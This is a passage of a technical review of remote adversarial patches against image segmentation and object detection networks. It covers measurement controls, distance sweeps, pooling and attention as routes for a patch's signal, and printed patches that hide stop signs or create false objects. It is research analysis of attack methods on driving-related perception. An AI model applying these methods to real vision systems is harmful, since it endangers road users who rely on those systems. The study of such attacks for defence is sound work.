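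Woo and Lee's test shows why a control is needed. Unoptimised strips on the ground around a car cut mAP from 56.22% to 27.28%, and optimised strips cut it to 7.46%, so about 59% of the total drop needed no optimisation. If the test had compared only clean and attacked images, the whole drop would have seemed due to the adversarial pattern. Woo and Lee attributed the loss mainly to the optimised patterns, which their objectness scores support but their mAP figures do not. Objectness scores fell by 20.65% with the control strips and by 85.51% with the optimised ones.

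Pavlitskaya and colleagues built the control into the score itself. For their 2022 study of YOLOv3, they defined success as

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\!\left(0,\ 1-\frac{n_i^{\text{adv}}}{n_i^{\text{white}}}\right)$$

where N is the number of images, and the two counts are the objects detected in image i with the adversarial patch and with a white patch in the same place. If the detector finds four objects with the white patch and one with the adversarial patch, the image scores 0.75. Other plain colours gave no significantly different results.

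The formula has two weaknesses. It compares total detections, so a patch that hides two real objects and creates two false ones scores zero. It also replaces negative values with zero, so chance increases in detections cannot cancel chance decreases, and even a harmless patch may score slightly above zero.

Pavlitskaya and colleagues used this score to compare ways of positioning a patch during training. The patch covered 5.8% of the image. Random placement again produced patches that were far more robust to being moved than those trained only at the centre. Placing the patch within a window that grew during training worked almost as well, scoring 68.3% compared with 72.1% for random placement. Varying the position between images in the same training batch raised the random-placement score by 1.4 points. This gain, averaged over five runs, may be partly noise, because runs that differed only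 in their random seed varied by up to 3.75%.

Plain patches do not control for the strong, complex textures that optimised patches usually have, which might disturb a network whatever their exact pattern. A patch optimised against a different network is a stricter control. Shekhar and colleagues tested seven models against one another's patches to study transfer, but their results also provide this control. With a patch trained on another model, mIoU was always within 0.25 percentage points of its value with random noise, so the large losses depended on patterns fitted to the particular network.

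Researchers can rule out direct attacks by excluding images in which the patch overlaps the target, as *Role of Spatial Context* did for each object class.

False detections at the patch can also lower AP, even when the detector misses no real objects. Suppose a detector finds all ten pedestrians in a test set, and a patch adds ten false "pedestrian" boxes with higher confidence. Precision never exceeds one half, so AP drops from 1 to 0.5 or less. Liu and colleagues found that DPatch lowered mAP by a similar amount wherever they put it. They attributed this to Faster R-CNN treating the patch as the only valid region, but it might look like influence over the whole image. *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* discarded false positives at the patch before calculating mAP, so that a drop would mainly reflect lost objects.

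The last control is to keep the other predictions fixed. A patch that scrambles the entire output also changes the target region, which is still a remote effect but gives the attacker little control. If nearly all pixels outside F keep their labels, as they did in Nakka and Salzmann's attacks, the attacker can change the prediction for one chosen object without disrupting the rest of the scene.

### Varying the distance

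A distance sweep measures the attack's success at increasing gaps between the patch and the target. The patch should stay the same size, because a larger patch gives the attacker more pixels to alter. In Nakka and Salzmann's sweep, the attacker could alter every background pixel beyond a minimum distance, so increasing that distance also left fewer pixels to alter. Success fell with distance in every network, but the fall reflects both the greater distance and the smaller number of pixels.

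Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, pasted a patch of constant size at many positions in a photograph of an indoor scene and recorded YOLOv3's confidence in a tennis racket. The patch lost its effect when its edge was about 400 pixels from the edge of the racket's box. This result is for one object in one scene, and they used the same patch, designed to suppress all detections, at every position. A patch optimised at 400 pixels specifically to hide the racket might have worked. The cleanest design would train a new patch of the same size at each distance and also test a control patch at each position.

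Distance alone may not fully describe a patch's effect, because two positions equally far from an object can cover different parts of the scene, and one may be much closer to the edge of the image. Huang and colleagues mapped a detector's response on an 11×11 grid of patch positions, which shows how the response varies with direction as well as distance.

### Why scores differ between studies

Larger patches usually do more damage. When *OmniPatch* increased the patch's area from 1.9% to 7.6% of the image, the mIoU of the convolutional network PIDNet-S fell from 0.730 to 0.597. On the pyramid-pooling network PSPNet, Nakka and Salzmann's universal patch changed 3% of the labels when it covered 1% of the image and 83% when it covered 9%. The target region in that test was the entire image, so up to 9 of the 83 percentage points could come from pixels under the patch.

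A patch's position can matter as much as its size. OmniPatch's standard method puts the patch where a substitute network is least certain of its labels, often around poles. PIDNet-S scored 0.730 with the patch there, 0.813 with it placed at random, and 0.829 with it at the centre.

Distances measured in pixels depend on image resolution. Nakka and Salzmann ran Cityscapes images at half their full width and height, so a gap of 150 pixels in their tests corresponds to 300 pixels in the original. Resizing an image doesn't change the network's receptive field in pixels, so a field 500 pixels wide spans about half the width of the smaller image and a quarter of the width of the original. Distances are therefore easier to compare if papers also report them as a share of the image or of the receptive field.

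The success threshold is partly arbitrary. *SwitchPatch* (2025) counts a segmentation attack as successful only if the IoU inside the attacker's chosen region changes by at least 0.5 and the new labels match the attacker's goal. A patch that relabels 40% of a car's pixels would probably fail that test but have a pixel success rate of 40%. For detectors, Pavlitskaya and colleagues ignored boxes with confidence below 0.5, while *Role of Spatial Context* kept every box above 0.005. If a patch lowers an object's confidence from 0.9 to 0.1, the object disappears under the first rule but is still detected under the second.

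Limits on the attacker matter most when researchers compare networks. Nakka and Salzmann varied the size of each optimisation step in an attack and allowed at most 100 steps. With the smallest step, no pixel could change by more than about a quarter of one brightness level out of 255. This attack changed the predictions for 5% of the targeted pixels both in FCN, an early convolutional network that uses little context, and in DANet, which uses attention. With steps ten times as large, it changed 29% in FCN and 79% in DANet. At the largest step size, the figures were 61% and 90%. Under the weakest attack, DANet had looked as robust as FCN by this measure and more robust by mIoU.

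The method also set the top figure of 90%, because the attack stopped once it had changed 90% of the targeted pixels. Three of the five networks reached that limit, so the experiment can't be used to rank those three against each other.

Attention layers are especially easy to test with too weak an attack, because ordinary losses can pass very little gradient through the attention weights. A claim of robustness is more convincing if the researchers kept strengthening the attack until its success stopped rising.

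The same problem affects patches trained on one network and tested on another. PIDNet-M appeared immune to a patch that Shekhar and colleagues had trained on the smaller PIDNet-S, scoring 0.8615, almost exactly its score with random noise. OmniPatch, which was not trained on PIDNet-M either, lowered the score to 0.739. But this comparison overstates how much better the patch itself is, because the older patch was at the centre of the image and OmniPatch was in its preferred position. With OmniPatch also at the centre, PIDNet-M scored 0.819, so position accounted for about two thirds of the difference.

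### Testing every position

If position matters this much, testing one or two places may miss the worst case. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) tested positions densely to build PatchMap, a dataset for image classifiers. They moved ten existing patches, at widths of 50, 25 and 10 pixels, across ImageNet photographs 224 pixels wide in steps of two pixels, and recorded the class and confidence that a ResNet-50 classifier gave at each position. Running every combination on all 50,000 validation images would take nearly 19 billion predictions. The first release contains about 100 million, so it covers positions densely but cannot include every position for every image and patch.

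The 50-pixel "plate" patch caused an error in at least one position for 84% of the images that the network had classified correctly. A random position caused an error for only 39%. Even the 10-pixel version, which covers 0.2% of the image, caused an error in at least one position for 69% of images.

The gap between the best patch position and a random one is the most useful result for other tasks, because an average over positions greatly understates the danger from an attacker who can choose where to place the patch. PatchMap also measures the share of images that a patch fools at more than a given fraction of positions, which distinguishes a patch that works almost anywhere from one that needs an exact spot.

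PatchMap had no control patch. Some successful positions cover the part of the object that the classifier relied on, and with thousands of attempts per image, a tiny patch may change a borderline classification by chance. Kimhi and colleagues' recommended placement makes covering that part more likely, because it uses a segmentation network to put the patch on the object. This raised success on ResNet-50 from 39% to 46%, but a remote attack requires the patch to be away from the object.

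The success rates do not carry over to segmentation or detection. A classifier has one output for the whole image, so there is no separate target region whose distance from the patch could be measured. In a segmentation network, each patch position produces a map of changed labels, and a patch that has no effect on one car may erase another. An equivalent benchmark would have to record results for each pair of patch position and target, exclude pairs that overlap, and repeat the sweep with a control. Kimhi and colleagues also kept each patch's pattern fixed as they moved it, so their maps show where existing patches work and may miss places where a newly trained one would succeed.

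Recent benchmarks for detection and segmentation don't measure remote effects. Zheng and colleagues' 2025 collection has 94,000 images, made with 13 attack methods against 11 detectors, but its patches are on the people they are meant to hide. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) compares many segmentation and detection networks, and its segmentation attacks include SegPGD and CosPGD, which alter the whole image. *AdvScene* comes closest to a spatial sweep. It reconstructs real scenes in 3D and maps the viewpoints and distances from which a fixed patch works. It also compares the usual method, pasting a transformed patch into a flat image, with printed patches. The usual method predicted high success at close, oblique angles where the real patch almost never worked. However, AdvScene's patches are attached to the target object, so it varies the distance between the camera and the object, not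 between the patch and the target.

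## Dilated convolution and pooling in segmentation networks

A patch can change a distant pixel's label only if the layers in between pass its signal along. When Nakka and Salzmann attacked five segmentation networks, the one with dilated convolution was only slightly more vulnerable to changes to distant pixels than the ordinary convolutional network, while those with pooling or attention were far more vulnerable.

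### The route from patch to target

Suppose an image is 1,024 pixels wide and 512 high, and a patch ends 100 pixels to the left of a pedestrian. The network's early layers shrink the image to an eighth of its width and height, giving a feature map of 128 × 64 positions. The 100-pixel gap becomes 12.5 positions, so the patch's signal has to move about 13 positions to reach the pedestrian.

In a plain fully convolutional network (FCN), a 3×3 layer combines each position only with its immediate neighbours. The patch's signal therefore moves at most one position per layer and needs 13 layers to cross the gap. At every layer it mixes with features of the road and buildings in between. Most of the signal stays near the patch, because most routes through the layers end close to where they began.

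A dilated residual network (DRN) replaces some ordinary layers with dilated ones. With a dilation of 4, the signal moves up to four positions, or 32 image pixels, per layer and can cross the gap in four layers. It mixes with other features fewer times on the way, but it still spreads outwards layer by layer and weakens with distance.

PSPNet's pyramid pooling gives every position the average of the feature map over the whole image, as well as its average over the cell containing that position in each of three finer grids. The whole-image average includes the patch's signal and carries it to the pedestrian's position in one step.

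In that whole-image average, a patch 500 pixels away has the same weight as one of equal area 10 pixels away. A patch that covers 1% of the image supplies about 1% of the average, so it must change a feature by 100 units across its area to shift the average by one unit. The finest grid dilutes the signal less because its regions measure only about 171 × 85 pixels. The same patch could fill up to 36% of one region, but that region's average goes only to positions within it.

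To see how an attack changes PSPNet's features, Nakka and Salzmann found the class whose usual features on training images were closest to those at each position. In their attacked examples, the closest class shifted towards the attacker's label in the final layers, and the closest classes at the pooling layer were completely wrong. This is consistent with the attack's signal arriving through pooling, though a handful of examples can't rule out other routes.

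### Five networks under the same attack

Nakka and Salzmann used trained FCN, DRN, PSPNet, PSANet and DANet models that other researchers had released. PSANet and DANet use attention.

PSPNet and FCN are the best-matched pair because they came from the same release and had the same 50-layer backbone, ResNet-50, so they differ mainly in the pooling module. DRN and FCN are a poorer match because DRN had only 22 layers and came from a different release. FCN's backbone may also contain dilated layers, since Nakka and Salzmann describe it only as ResNet-50.

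The test images were 150 Cityscapes street scenes, shrunk to 1,024 × 512 pixels, in which vehicles filled more than 8% of the picture. All 150 contained a car and 115 contained a person, but only seven contained a train. Nakka and Salzmann chose scenes with large vehicles because a small object lies entirely within the immediate receptive field of its surroundings, so even a network with a small receptive field could be vulnerable.

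The attacker added noise to the background so that the network would give people and vehicles the label of the nearest background class. Nakka and Salzmann limited the noise in two ways. An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to any single pixel value. An ℓ2 limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can change some pixels a lot by changing others very little.

At first, the attacker could alter the entire background, right up to the edge of each vehicle. With changes of at most about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255, the attack relabelled 56% of target pixels in DRN and 85% in both PSPNet and PSANet, compared with 29% in FCN. With the loosest limit, it relabelled 86% in DRN and 61% in FCN.

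### Increasing the distance

In their distance test, Nakka and Salzmann moved the noise farther and farther from every person and vehicle. The table shows the share of target pixels that the network gave the attacker's chosen label under the ℓ∞ limit.

| Network | Main source of wider context | At least 50 pixels away | At least 100 pixels away | At least 150 pixels away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | None added | 2% | 0% | 0% |
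| DRN | Dilation | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| PSPNet | Pyramid pooling | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | Attention | 71% | 65% | 47% |
| DANet | Attention | 81% | 43% | 10% |

At 100 pixels, the attack had almost no effect on DRN, while PSPNet was still 20 times as vulnerable. DANet, which uses attention, was less vulnerable than the pooling-based PSPNet at both 100 and 150 pixels, so attention did not always reach further than pooling.

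The theoretical receptive field of a standard ResNet-50 is 483 pixels wide, so it extends about 240 pixels to each side of an output. Noise 150 pixels from the edge of a car was therefore within the field of some of the car's pixels, but FCN's result at that distance was zero because the noise's influence was too weak to change their labels. PSPNet has the same backbone, so pooling probably accounts for most of its 23%.

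The table gives the minimum distance between the noise and the target pixels. These vehicles were large, so an attack has to reach well past that distance to relabel most of a car. For example, if a car is 200 pixels wide and all the noise is at least 100 pixels from its outline, its centre is at least 200 pixels from the noise horizontally.

The table also leaves out pixels that changed to some other wrong label. Nakka and Salzmann include these in the supplement to their 2019 preprint. With noise at least 100 pixels away, 97% of target pixels in PSANet lost their original label, as did 86% in PSPNet, 53% in DANet and 5% in DRN. For a driving system, losing the label "person" may be dangerous whatever replaces it, so the targeted rate understates the damage.

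DRN looks more vulnerable when measured by mIoU. Inside the target region, its mIoU with the clean prediction fell to 0.73 at 100 pixels, although the predictions changed for only 5% of the pixels there. Since mIoU weights all classes equally, the changes probably affected mainly the less common classes.

The ℓ2 attacks produced a similar pattern. At 100 pixels, the success rate was 2% for FCN, 3% for DRN, 26% for DANet and 66% for PSANet. PSPNet's result is uncertain because the main table gives 23% at 100 pixels and 0% at 150, while the preprint's supplement gives 56% and 20%. The supplement is probably right, because its figures are close to the ℓ∞ results and the main table's entry for 100 pixels is identical to the ℓ∞ entry for 150, which suggests a copying error.

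Unlike in a real patch attack, the attacker in this test could alter all the background beyond the minimum distance, fitted new noise to every image and never had to print anything. The limit on the noise also allowed changes of up to 127 brightness levels out of 255, although Nakka and Salzmann describe their image-specific perturbations as imperceptible. The largest change to a pixel averaged 64 to 77 levels in the attacks on PSANet and 110 to 120 in those on DRN.

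Attackers also have less usable background at greater distances, which affects the results. In the FCN attacks, as the distance rose from 50 to 150 pixels, the largest change per pixel stayed the same but the ℓ2 norm of the noise fell from 43 to 22. If the typical change per pixel also stayed the same, the attacker could alter only about a quarter as many pixels at the greater distance. Much of PSPNet's drop from 73% to 23% may therefore come from the smaller area, because pooling dilutes a small perturbation wherever it lies. Comparisons between networks at the same distance are more reliable, since each attacker had roughly the same background available.

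The conclusion about dilation comes from one shallow network. *ConSeg* (2025), which presents an attack that plants a hidden trigger in a segmentation network during training, describes a common alternative, atrous spatial pyramid pooling, which applies several dilation rates to the same feature map and combines the results. None of the five networks used it. A deeper network with higher dilation rates might also be more vulnerable than this DRN.

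Nakka and Salzmann concluded that more accurate networks are more sensitive to indirect attacks. PSPNet and PSANet fit this conclusion, with clean mIoU scores of 0.73 and 0.72 compared with FCN's 0.66. But DRN was more vulnerable than FCN despite being slightly less accurate, at 0.64, and DANet scored only 0.67.

A sixth network, a U-Net trained by Nakka and Salzmann, fits the claim even less well. A U-Net shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it again, so a step in its middle layers covers many image pixels. Its mIoU on clean images was only 0.337, yet the attack relabelled 60% of its target pixels from 100 pixels away and 47% from 150, about the same as in PSANet. A distant attack can therefore work on a network that lacks high accuracy, pyramid pooling and attention. Some of this vulnerability may be general fragility, though. Noise of less than one brightness level across the whole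 background changed the labels of 29% of the U-Net's target pixels, compared with 6% to 22% in the other networks.

### Searching for the most sensitive background

An attacker with a limited area to alter would want to know which parts of the background matter most. To find them, Nakka and Salzmann divided the background into blocks 60 pixels high and 120 wide, and added a penalty that favours leaving whole blocks untouched:

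$$\delta^*=\arg\min_\delta\ \lambda_2\sum_{b=1}^{T}\lVert M_b\odot\delta\rVert_2+\lambda_1\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+L(\delta)$$

Here δ is the noise, $M_b$ selects block b of T, and L is the usual attack loss. The λ1 term keeps the noise small overall. The λ2 term is the group-sparsity penalty, which adds up the size of the noise in each block without squaring it.

The group penalty empties blocks because it does not square the size of their noise. If the noise in one block has size 0.01, the paper's Cityscapes settings (λ2 = 100 and λ1 = 0.01) give a group penalty of 1 and a squared penalty of 0.000001. Because even a little noise adds a large group penalty, the optimiser clears a block completely unless altering it lowers the attack loss by more than the added penalty.

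Nakka and Salzmann searched in two stages. They first solved the full problem and ranked the blocks by how much noise remained in each. They then kept only the highest-ranked blocks, set λ2 to zero and optimised the noise again within them. The table shows how targeted success changed as they kept less of the background.

| Network and dataset | 25% of background | 15% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
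| FCN, Cityscapes | 12% | 6% | 4% | 1% |
| DRN, Cityscapes | 23% | 13% | 9% | 4.5% |
| PSPNet, Cityscapes | 70% | 54% | 42% | 21% |
| PSANet, Cityscapes | 78% | 71% | 64% | 44% |
| DANet, Cityscapes | 64% | 43% | 30% | 21% |
| FCN, PASCAL VOC | 32% | 27% | 22% | 12% |
| PSANet, PASCAL VOC | 68% | 77% | 80% | 69% |

People and vehicles filled about 14% of the Cityscapes images, so 5% of the background was roughly 4% of the image, or three blocks. Altering three blocks was enough to relabel 44% of the target pixels in PSANet. In FCN, an attacker would probably need a block close to every object, and three blocks are too few for that.

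Nakka and Salzmann inferred from these results that a small sticker could make moving objects disappear from a network's output, but their experiment did not show this. The blocks could be in separate parts of the scene, and the noise was tailored to a single image. The search also set no minimum distance, so a chosen block might touch the car it was meant to hide. The table is better evidence of how much of the background an attacker must alter than of how far the altered areas can be from the object.

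The PASCAL VOC rows come from the ECCV 2020 version. The preprint's main table repeats the Cityscapes numbers in these rows for both networks, but the figures in its supplement are within about a point of the ECCV ones. FCN was considerably more vulnerable on PASCAL VOC, where the attacker relabelled objects of 20 classes as background.

PSANet's PASCAL VOC results also show that the optimiser did not always find the best attack. Success rose from 68% to 80% as the available background shrank from 25% to 10%. The larger area contained all the blocks in the smaller one, so an ideal attacker could have left the extra blocks unchanged and done at least as well. A difference of about ten points between two networks in this test may therefore be due as much to the optimiser as to the networks.

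### One patch for every image

Nakka and Salzmann also trained a universal patch for each network on 100 Cityscapes images and tested it on the other 400. They placed the patch at the centre of the image, where it added noise of up to 77 brightness levels to the scene beneath it. They trained it to change as many labels as possible to any wrong class.

The success rate includes pixels under the patch and right beside it, but the number of changed labels still sets a lower limit on how far the effect spread. This limit is the width of the border the changed pixels would fill if they were packed as tightly as possible around the patch. The last column of the table gives it to the nearest 10 pixels.

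| Network | Patch covers 1% of image | 2.3% | 4% | 9% | Minimum spread from the 9% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 2% | 4% | 9% | 18% | 40 pixels |
| DRN | 3% | 8% | 14% | 28% | 80 pixels |
| DANet | 4% | 10% | 15% | 42% | 120 pixels |
| PSPNet | 3% | 11% | 27% | 83% | 270 pixels |
| PSANet | 37% | 60% | 70% | 90% | 310 pixels |

FCN's result can be explained without any long-range effect, and DRN's with only a modest one. In Nakka and Salzmann's example images, the damage to FCN stayed within the attacked area. The labels that changed in PSPNet and PSANet could not all have been near the patch. Even the smallest patch changed so many labels in PSANet that some must have been about 180 pixels away.

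PSPNet's success rate rose steeply as the patch grew, which fits the way pooling dilutes a small patch. PSANet's attention weights depend on the image, so a small patch can receive far more weight than its area alone would give it. That may explain why the smallest patch worked so much better on PSANet. DANet also uses attention, however, and barely reacted to the same size of patch. The ranking changed on PASCAL VOC too, where patches covering 1% of the image changed 6% of the labels in FCN and 4% in PSANet. PSANet became clearly more vulnerable only when the patch covered 4% or more. (Mirsky's later tests also ranked PSPNet differently.)

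A patch designed to work on every image can have a shorter reach than one fitted to a single image. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) measured this on SegFormer-B0, a small transformer, by counting the vehicle pixels lost under a decal separately from those lost elsewhere on the vehicle. A decal fitted to a single frame removed 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside its footprint, or 26.2% if limited to printable colours. A decal designed for all vehicles removed only 3.0% or 6.5% of those pixels, depending on the version. The decals sat on the vehicles, so the attacks were not remote, but the comparison suggests that a universal patch's weak effect is poor evidence that a network is safe from a patch fitted to one scene. This may apply to DANet, where image-specific noise relabelled 43% of the target pixels from at least 100 pixels away.

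### Varying receptive field size

In *Delving into the Remote Adversarial Patch in Semantic Segmentation*, a poster at ICML's *Workshop on Socially Responsible Machine Learning* in July 2021, Cao, Sun and colleagues studied receptive field size by attacking models with fields of different sizes. They argued that the large fields created by dilation and attention expose networks to remote patches.

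Their abstract states that the attack "reduces the mIoU from 30% to 100%," which probably means that the reduction ranged from 30% to 100% across the models. It is unclear whether these are relative reductions or percentage points, and whether they apply to the target or the whole image. The abstract also does not state whether models with larger receptive fields lost more, so the figure is evidence that remote patches can be very effective, but not that larger fields make them more effective.

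Cao, Sun and colleagues also tested a patch printed on a road and report that it removed a vehicle from the network's output at several positions the attacker did not know in advance. This is closer to a practical attack than anything Nakka and Salzmann tried, because a patch on a road has to work on vehicles at varying distances. The abstract gives no success rate or range of distances for the road test, so the attack's strength is hard to judge.

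The same lead author later applied the idea to steering. In *Demo*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2022) put a patch on the back of a simulated van and diverted the lane-centring system of a car behind it. They attributed this effect to the large receptive fields of modern networks.

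## Attention as a direct path across the image

An attention layer, like global pooling, can carry a patch's signal to any part of the image in one step. Pooling gives each position a fixed weight, but attention computes the weights from the image, so an attacker who controls part of the image can influence how much weight the patch receives.

### Queries, keys and values

A vision transformer cuts the image into tiles, often 16×16 pixels, and converts each tile into a vector of features. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) describes the usual design, in which the network adds a code for each tile's position and then passes all the vectors through a stack of attention layers. A convolutional network can also contain an attention layer, which works on the vectors at each position of the feature map.

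Let $x_i$ be the feature vector at position i, out of n positions. The layer multiplies it by three learned matrices to produce a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then computes

$$a_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d},\qquad m_{ij}=\frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{n}e^{a_{il}}},\qquad y_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n}m_{ij}\,v_j$$

The score $a_{ij}$ measures how well the query at i matches the key at j, and d is the number of entries in each of those vectors. The middle formula, called softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The output $y_i$ is the weighted sum of the values from all positions.

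Suppose i is a position on a pedestrian and j is a position on a patch. The pedestrian's new features at i include $m_{ij}v_j$, however far apart the two positions are. Attention crosses the 100-pixel gap in one layer, while a plain convolutional network needed 13. The patch affects the pedestrian's features both through its value, which enters the sum, and through its key, which changes the weights of all the other values.

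A 512×512 image cut into 16-pixel tiles has 1,024 positions. If all the scores are equal, each position has a weight of about 0.1%, and the layer averages the image as global pooling does. If one position's score is 5 higher than the rest, its weight rises to about 13%, and if it is 7 higher, its weight exceeds half. The formula does not reduce the weight with distance, although a trained network may learn to favour nearby positions through the position codes.

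Global attention sums over the whole feature map at every position, so the computation grows with the square of the number of positions. To reduce it, the Swin transformer divides the map into windows and applies attention only within each one. It shifts the windows from one layer to the next so that information can cross their borders. If the windows are seven positions wide, a signal can move at most six positions per layer and needs at least three layers to cross a gap of 13. Windowed attention therefore spreads a signal step by step, as convolution does, but still computes its weights from the image.

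Some detection transformers replace global attention with deformable attention, in which each position draws on only a few points, at locations the network computes. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) points out that this breaks the assumption behind patches designed for global attention, that every position can give weight to the patch.

### One detector, with and without a non-local block

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of attention by adding a single attention layer to a convolutional detector and attacking both versions. The added layer was a non-local block, which a 2018 paper by Wang, Girshick and others had introduced. At position k the block computes

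$$z_k=W_z\,y_k+x_k,\qquad y_k=\frac{1}{C(x)}\sum_{m}e^{\theta(x_k)^{T}\phi(x_m)}\,g(x_m)$$

Here θ, φ and g produce the query, key and value, and C(x) normalises the weights. This is the attention formula without the division by √d. The block then adds its result to the original features, so a designer can insert it into an existing network.

Both detectors were Faster R-CNN models with a ResNet-101 backbone, trained on the COCO dataset of everyday photographs. Huang and colleagues inserted the block into one of them, between the third and fourth groups of residual layers. They trained a separate patch against each detector, so neither had the advantage of facing a patch made for the other.

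The disappearing attack aimed to hide stop signs. Huang and colleagues trained each patch on 721 frames from five in-car videos, always placing it below a sign and minimising the total "stop sign" probability over all candidate regions. They tested it on 4,073 frames from 36 other videos, with signs 21 to 660 pixels wide. The patch was 1.5 times as wide and as tall as the sign and did not touch it. An attack counted as successful if the detector missed at least one sign it had found in the clean frame.

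The appearing attack tried to make the detector find a boat, a class chosen because none of the videos contained one. The loss needed two parts, because otherwise the easiest solution is a patch that the detector labels as a boat. One part rewarded "boat" in regions that did not overlap the patch, and the other rewarded "background" in regions that did. The patch for this attack was twice the sign's width and height.

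| Result | Without the block | With the block |
|---|---|---|
| Frames in which a stop sign disappeared | 7.6% | 52.7% |
| Frames with a false boat wholly clear of the patch | 0% | 53.5% |
| Frames with a false boat that had less than 40% of its box on the patch | 6.6% | 55.4% |

The false boats are stronger evidence of a remote effect than the missing signs. A detector might miss a sign because the patch covered its post or the road beneath it, and Huang and colleagues did not test a plain patch to measure this. But covering some road is unlikely to make a detector find a boat elsewhere in the frame. The ordinary detector found boats only on or close to the patch, even though its patch was trained to produce them further away.

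The ordinary detector's ResNet-101 backbone already had a large theoretical receptive field, so the patch was probably within the receptive field of the features used to detect the sign in most frames, even without the block. Adding the block mainly strengthened the influence of distant parts of the image.

### Moving the patch around the sign

To test how far the effect reached, Huang and colleagues placed the trained patches at the centres of cells in an 11×11 grid around each sign. Each cell was 1.5 times the sign's width and height, so the outermost patches were centred 7.5 sign widths or heights away.

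With the block, the attack succeeded more than 10% of the time at every grid position and more than 30% of the time at most of them. Success was highest near the sign and roughly level farther away, except for a drop at the upper, lower and right-hand borders. Without the block, the patch worked only in a small, roughly circular area very close to the sign. One would expect this difference between a direct path across the image and a step-by-step one.

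The borders of the map are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues suggest that a patch at the edge of the image affects fewer positions in the block's input. The mix of images also changes near the borders, because the outer grid positions can fall outside the frame when the sign is large. In a frame 1,080 pixels high, a sign halfway up must be less than about 65 pixels tall for a patch to fit seven and a half sign heights above or below it. The top and bottom of the map therefore describe mainly small signs, which may be easier or harder to hide than large ones.

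Huang and colleagues trained their patches only below the sign, but the patches worked all over the grid. During training, the patches varied in size and position with the signs above them, unlike Pavlitskaya and colleagues' patch, which was trained at the centre and failed when moved by one pixel. A convolutional network also produces roughly the same features for a patch wherever it lies, and the non-local block adds up features from every position, so the direction from patch to sign matters little.

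### The printed patches

Huang and colleagues also printed a stop sign 19.3 centimetres wide and patches 28.5 centimetres wide, and filmed them outdoors with a smartphone. For the disappearing attack, they filmed six pairs of videos, each pair with and without the patch. The patch stood below or in front of the sign, at no fixed distance. It cut the detection rate from 87.2% to 48.0% according to the paper's text, or from 89.9% to 47.6% according to its table.

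In four more pairs of videos, the printed boat patch raised the share of frames with a false boat from 0.8% to 31.3%. Unlike the digital test, this count includes boats detected on the patch itself, so the remote effect may be smaller. There were also only ten scenes in total, and the roughly 110 to 120 frames from each video are far from independent.

Huang and colleagues did not include a plain patch in the printed tests, and they left out the ordinary detector because it had barely responded to the digital attacks. These tests therefore show that the patch still works when printed and filmed, but the evidence about the non-local block comes from the digital comparison.

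### The gradient through a non-local block

To explain the maps, Huang and colleagues calculated how much each input pixel affects one output of the block, using the same kind of derivative as Luo and colleagues. They simplified the block in two ways. Each layer has a single channel, so the features at a position are just one number, and the weight is the plain product $x_i x_j$ instead of an exponential. With n positions and a learned constant $W_g$, the output becomes

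$$y_i=\frac{W_g}{n}\,x_i\sum_{j}x_j^2$$

Differentiating with respect to the feature at position m gives

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_m}=\frac{W_g}{n}\times\begin{cases}\sum_{j\ne i}x_j^2+3x_i^2 & \text{if } m=i\\[4pt] 2\,x_i x_m & \text{if } m\ne i\end{cases}$$

The lower expression doesn't depend on the distance between i and m. To get from features back to image pixels, they multiplied by the gradient through the earlier convolutional layers. That gradient is a narrow Gaussian around each position, so a distant pixel affects the output mainly through the feature at its own location. The resulting effect peaks around position i, where the upper expression applies and the convolutional path also contributes, and is roughly constant across the rest of the image. The maps of attack success have the same shape.

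The derivation shows that a direct path exists but gives less information about its strength. If all the features have the same size, the gradient at position i is (n + 2)/2 times the gradient at any other position. With n = 1,000 positions, that is a factor of 501, so a small change at one distant position would have little effect.

A patch can overcome this by making its features large. Suppose it covers 20 of the 1,000 positions and makes the features there ten times their normal size. The sum of squares rises from 1,000 units to 980 + 2,000 = 2,980, so $y_i$ almost triples at every position outside the patch. The detector that Huang and colleagues attacked used exponential weights, which can grow much faster.

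They also state that the gradient is non-zero at every distant position as long as some feature is non-zero. In their formula this is true only if both $x_i$ and $x_m$ are non-zero, and ReLU layers set many features to exactly zero. In a real network with hundreds of channels, it is unlikely that every channel is zero at the same position, so the mistake has little practical effect. They assert the extension to many channels and exponential weights without working through it.

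### Comparing segmentation models

Yuan and colleagues compared segmentation models with no attention, windowed attention or global attention. They placed a 150×150 patch in the lower right corner of ADE20K images and optimised it separately for each image with DAG, an earlier attack on segmentation and detection networks.

The attacker has two tasks, both of which require changing the label of every pixel. In the Permute task, the attacker replaces each class in the image with a class that does not appear there, so every object keeps its outline but gets the wrong label. In the Strip task, the attacker must turn the whole label map into horizontal bands of absent classes, regardless of what the image contains. The score is the mIoU between the model's prediction and the attacker's target label map, so a higher score means a more successful attack.

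| Backbone and segmentation method | Attention | Permute | Strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, UPerNet | None | 5.86% | 4.67% |
| ResNet-101, FCN | None | 7.01% | 7.05% |
| PoolFormer, FPN | None | 9.57% | 9.47% |
| Swin, UPerNet | Windowed | 20.81% | 16.52% |
| Swin, SeMask | Windowed | 29.25% | 26.11% |
| ResNet-50, non-local | Global | 40.42% | 38.66% |
| MiT, SegFormer | Global | 49.32% | 40.01% |
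| ViT, Segmenter | Global | 74.57% | 64.21% |
| DeiT, UPerNet | Global | 79.16% | 85.11% |

The three groups' results do not overlap on either task. Another table in the same paper gives slightly different figures for some of these models, such as 70.41% for Segmenter on Permute and 28.66% for the non-local network on Strip, but the order of the groups is the same.

The patch would cover 8.6% of a 512×512 image. The scores below 10% are therefore about what we would expect if the attack changed labels only under and next to the patch. To score 75% or 85%, the attack must correctly relabel most of the image, including the corner opposite the patch.

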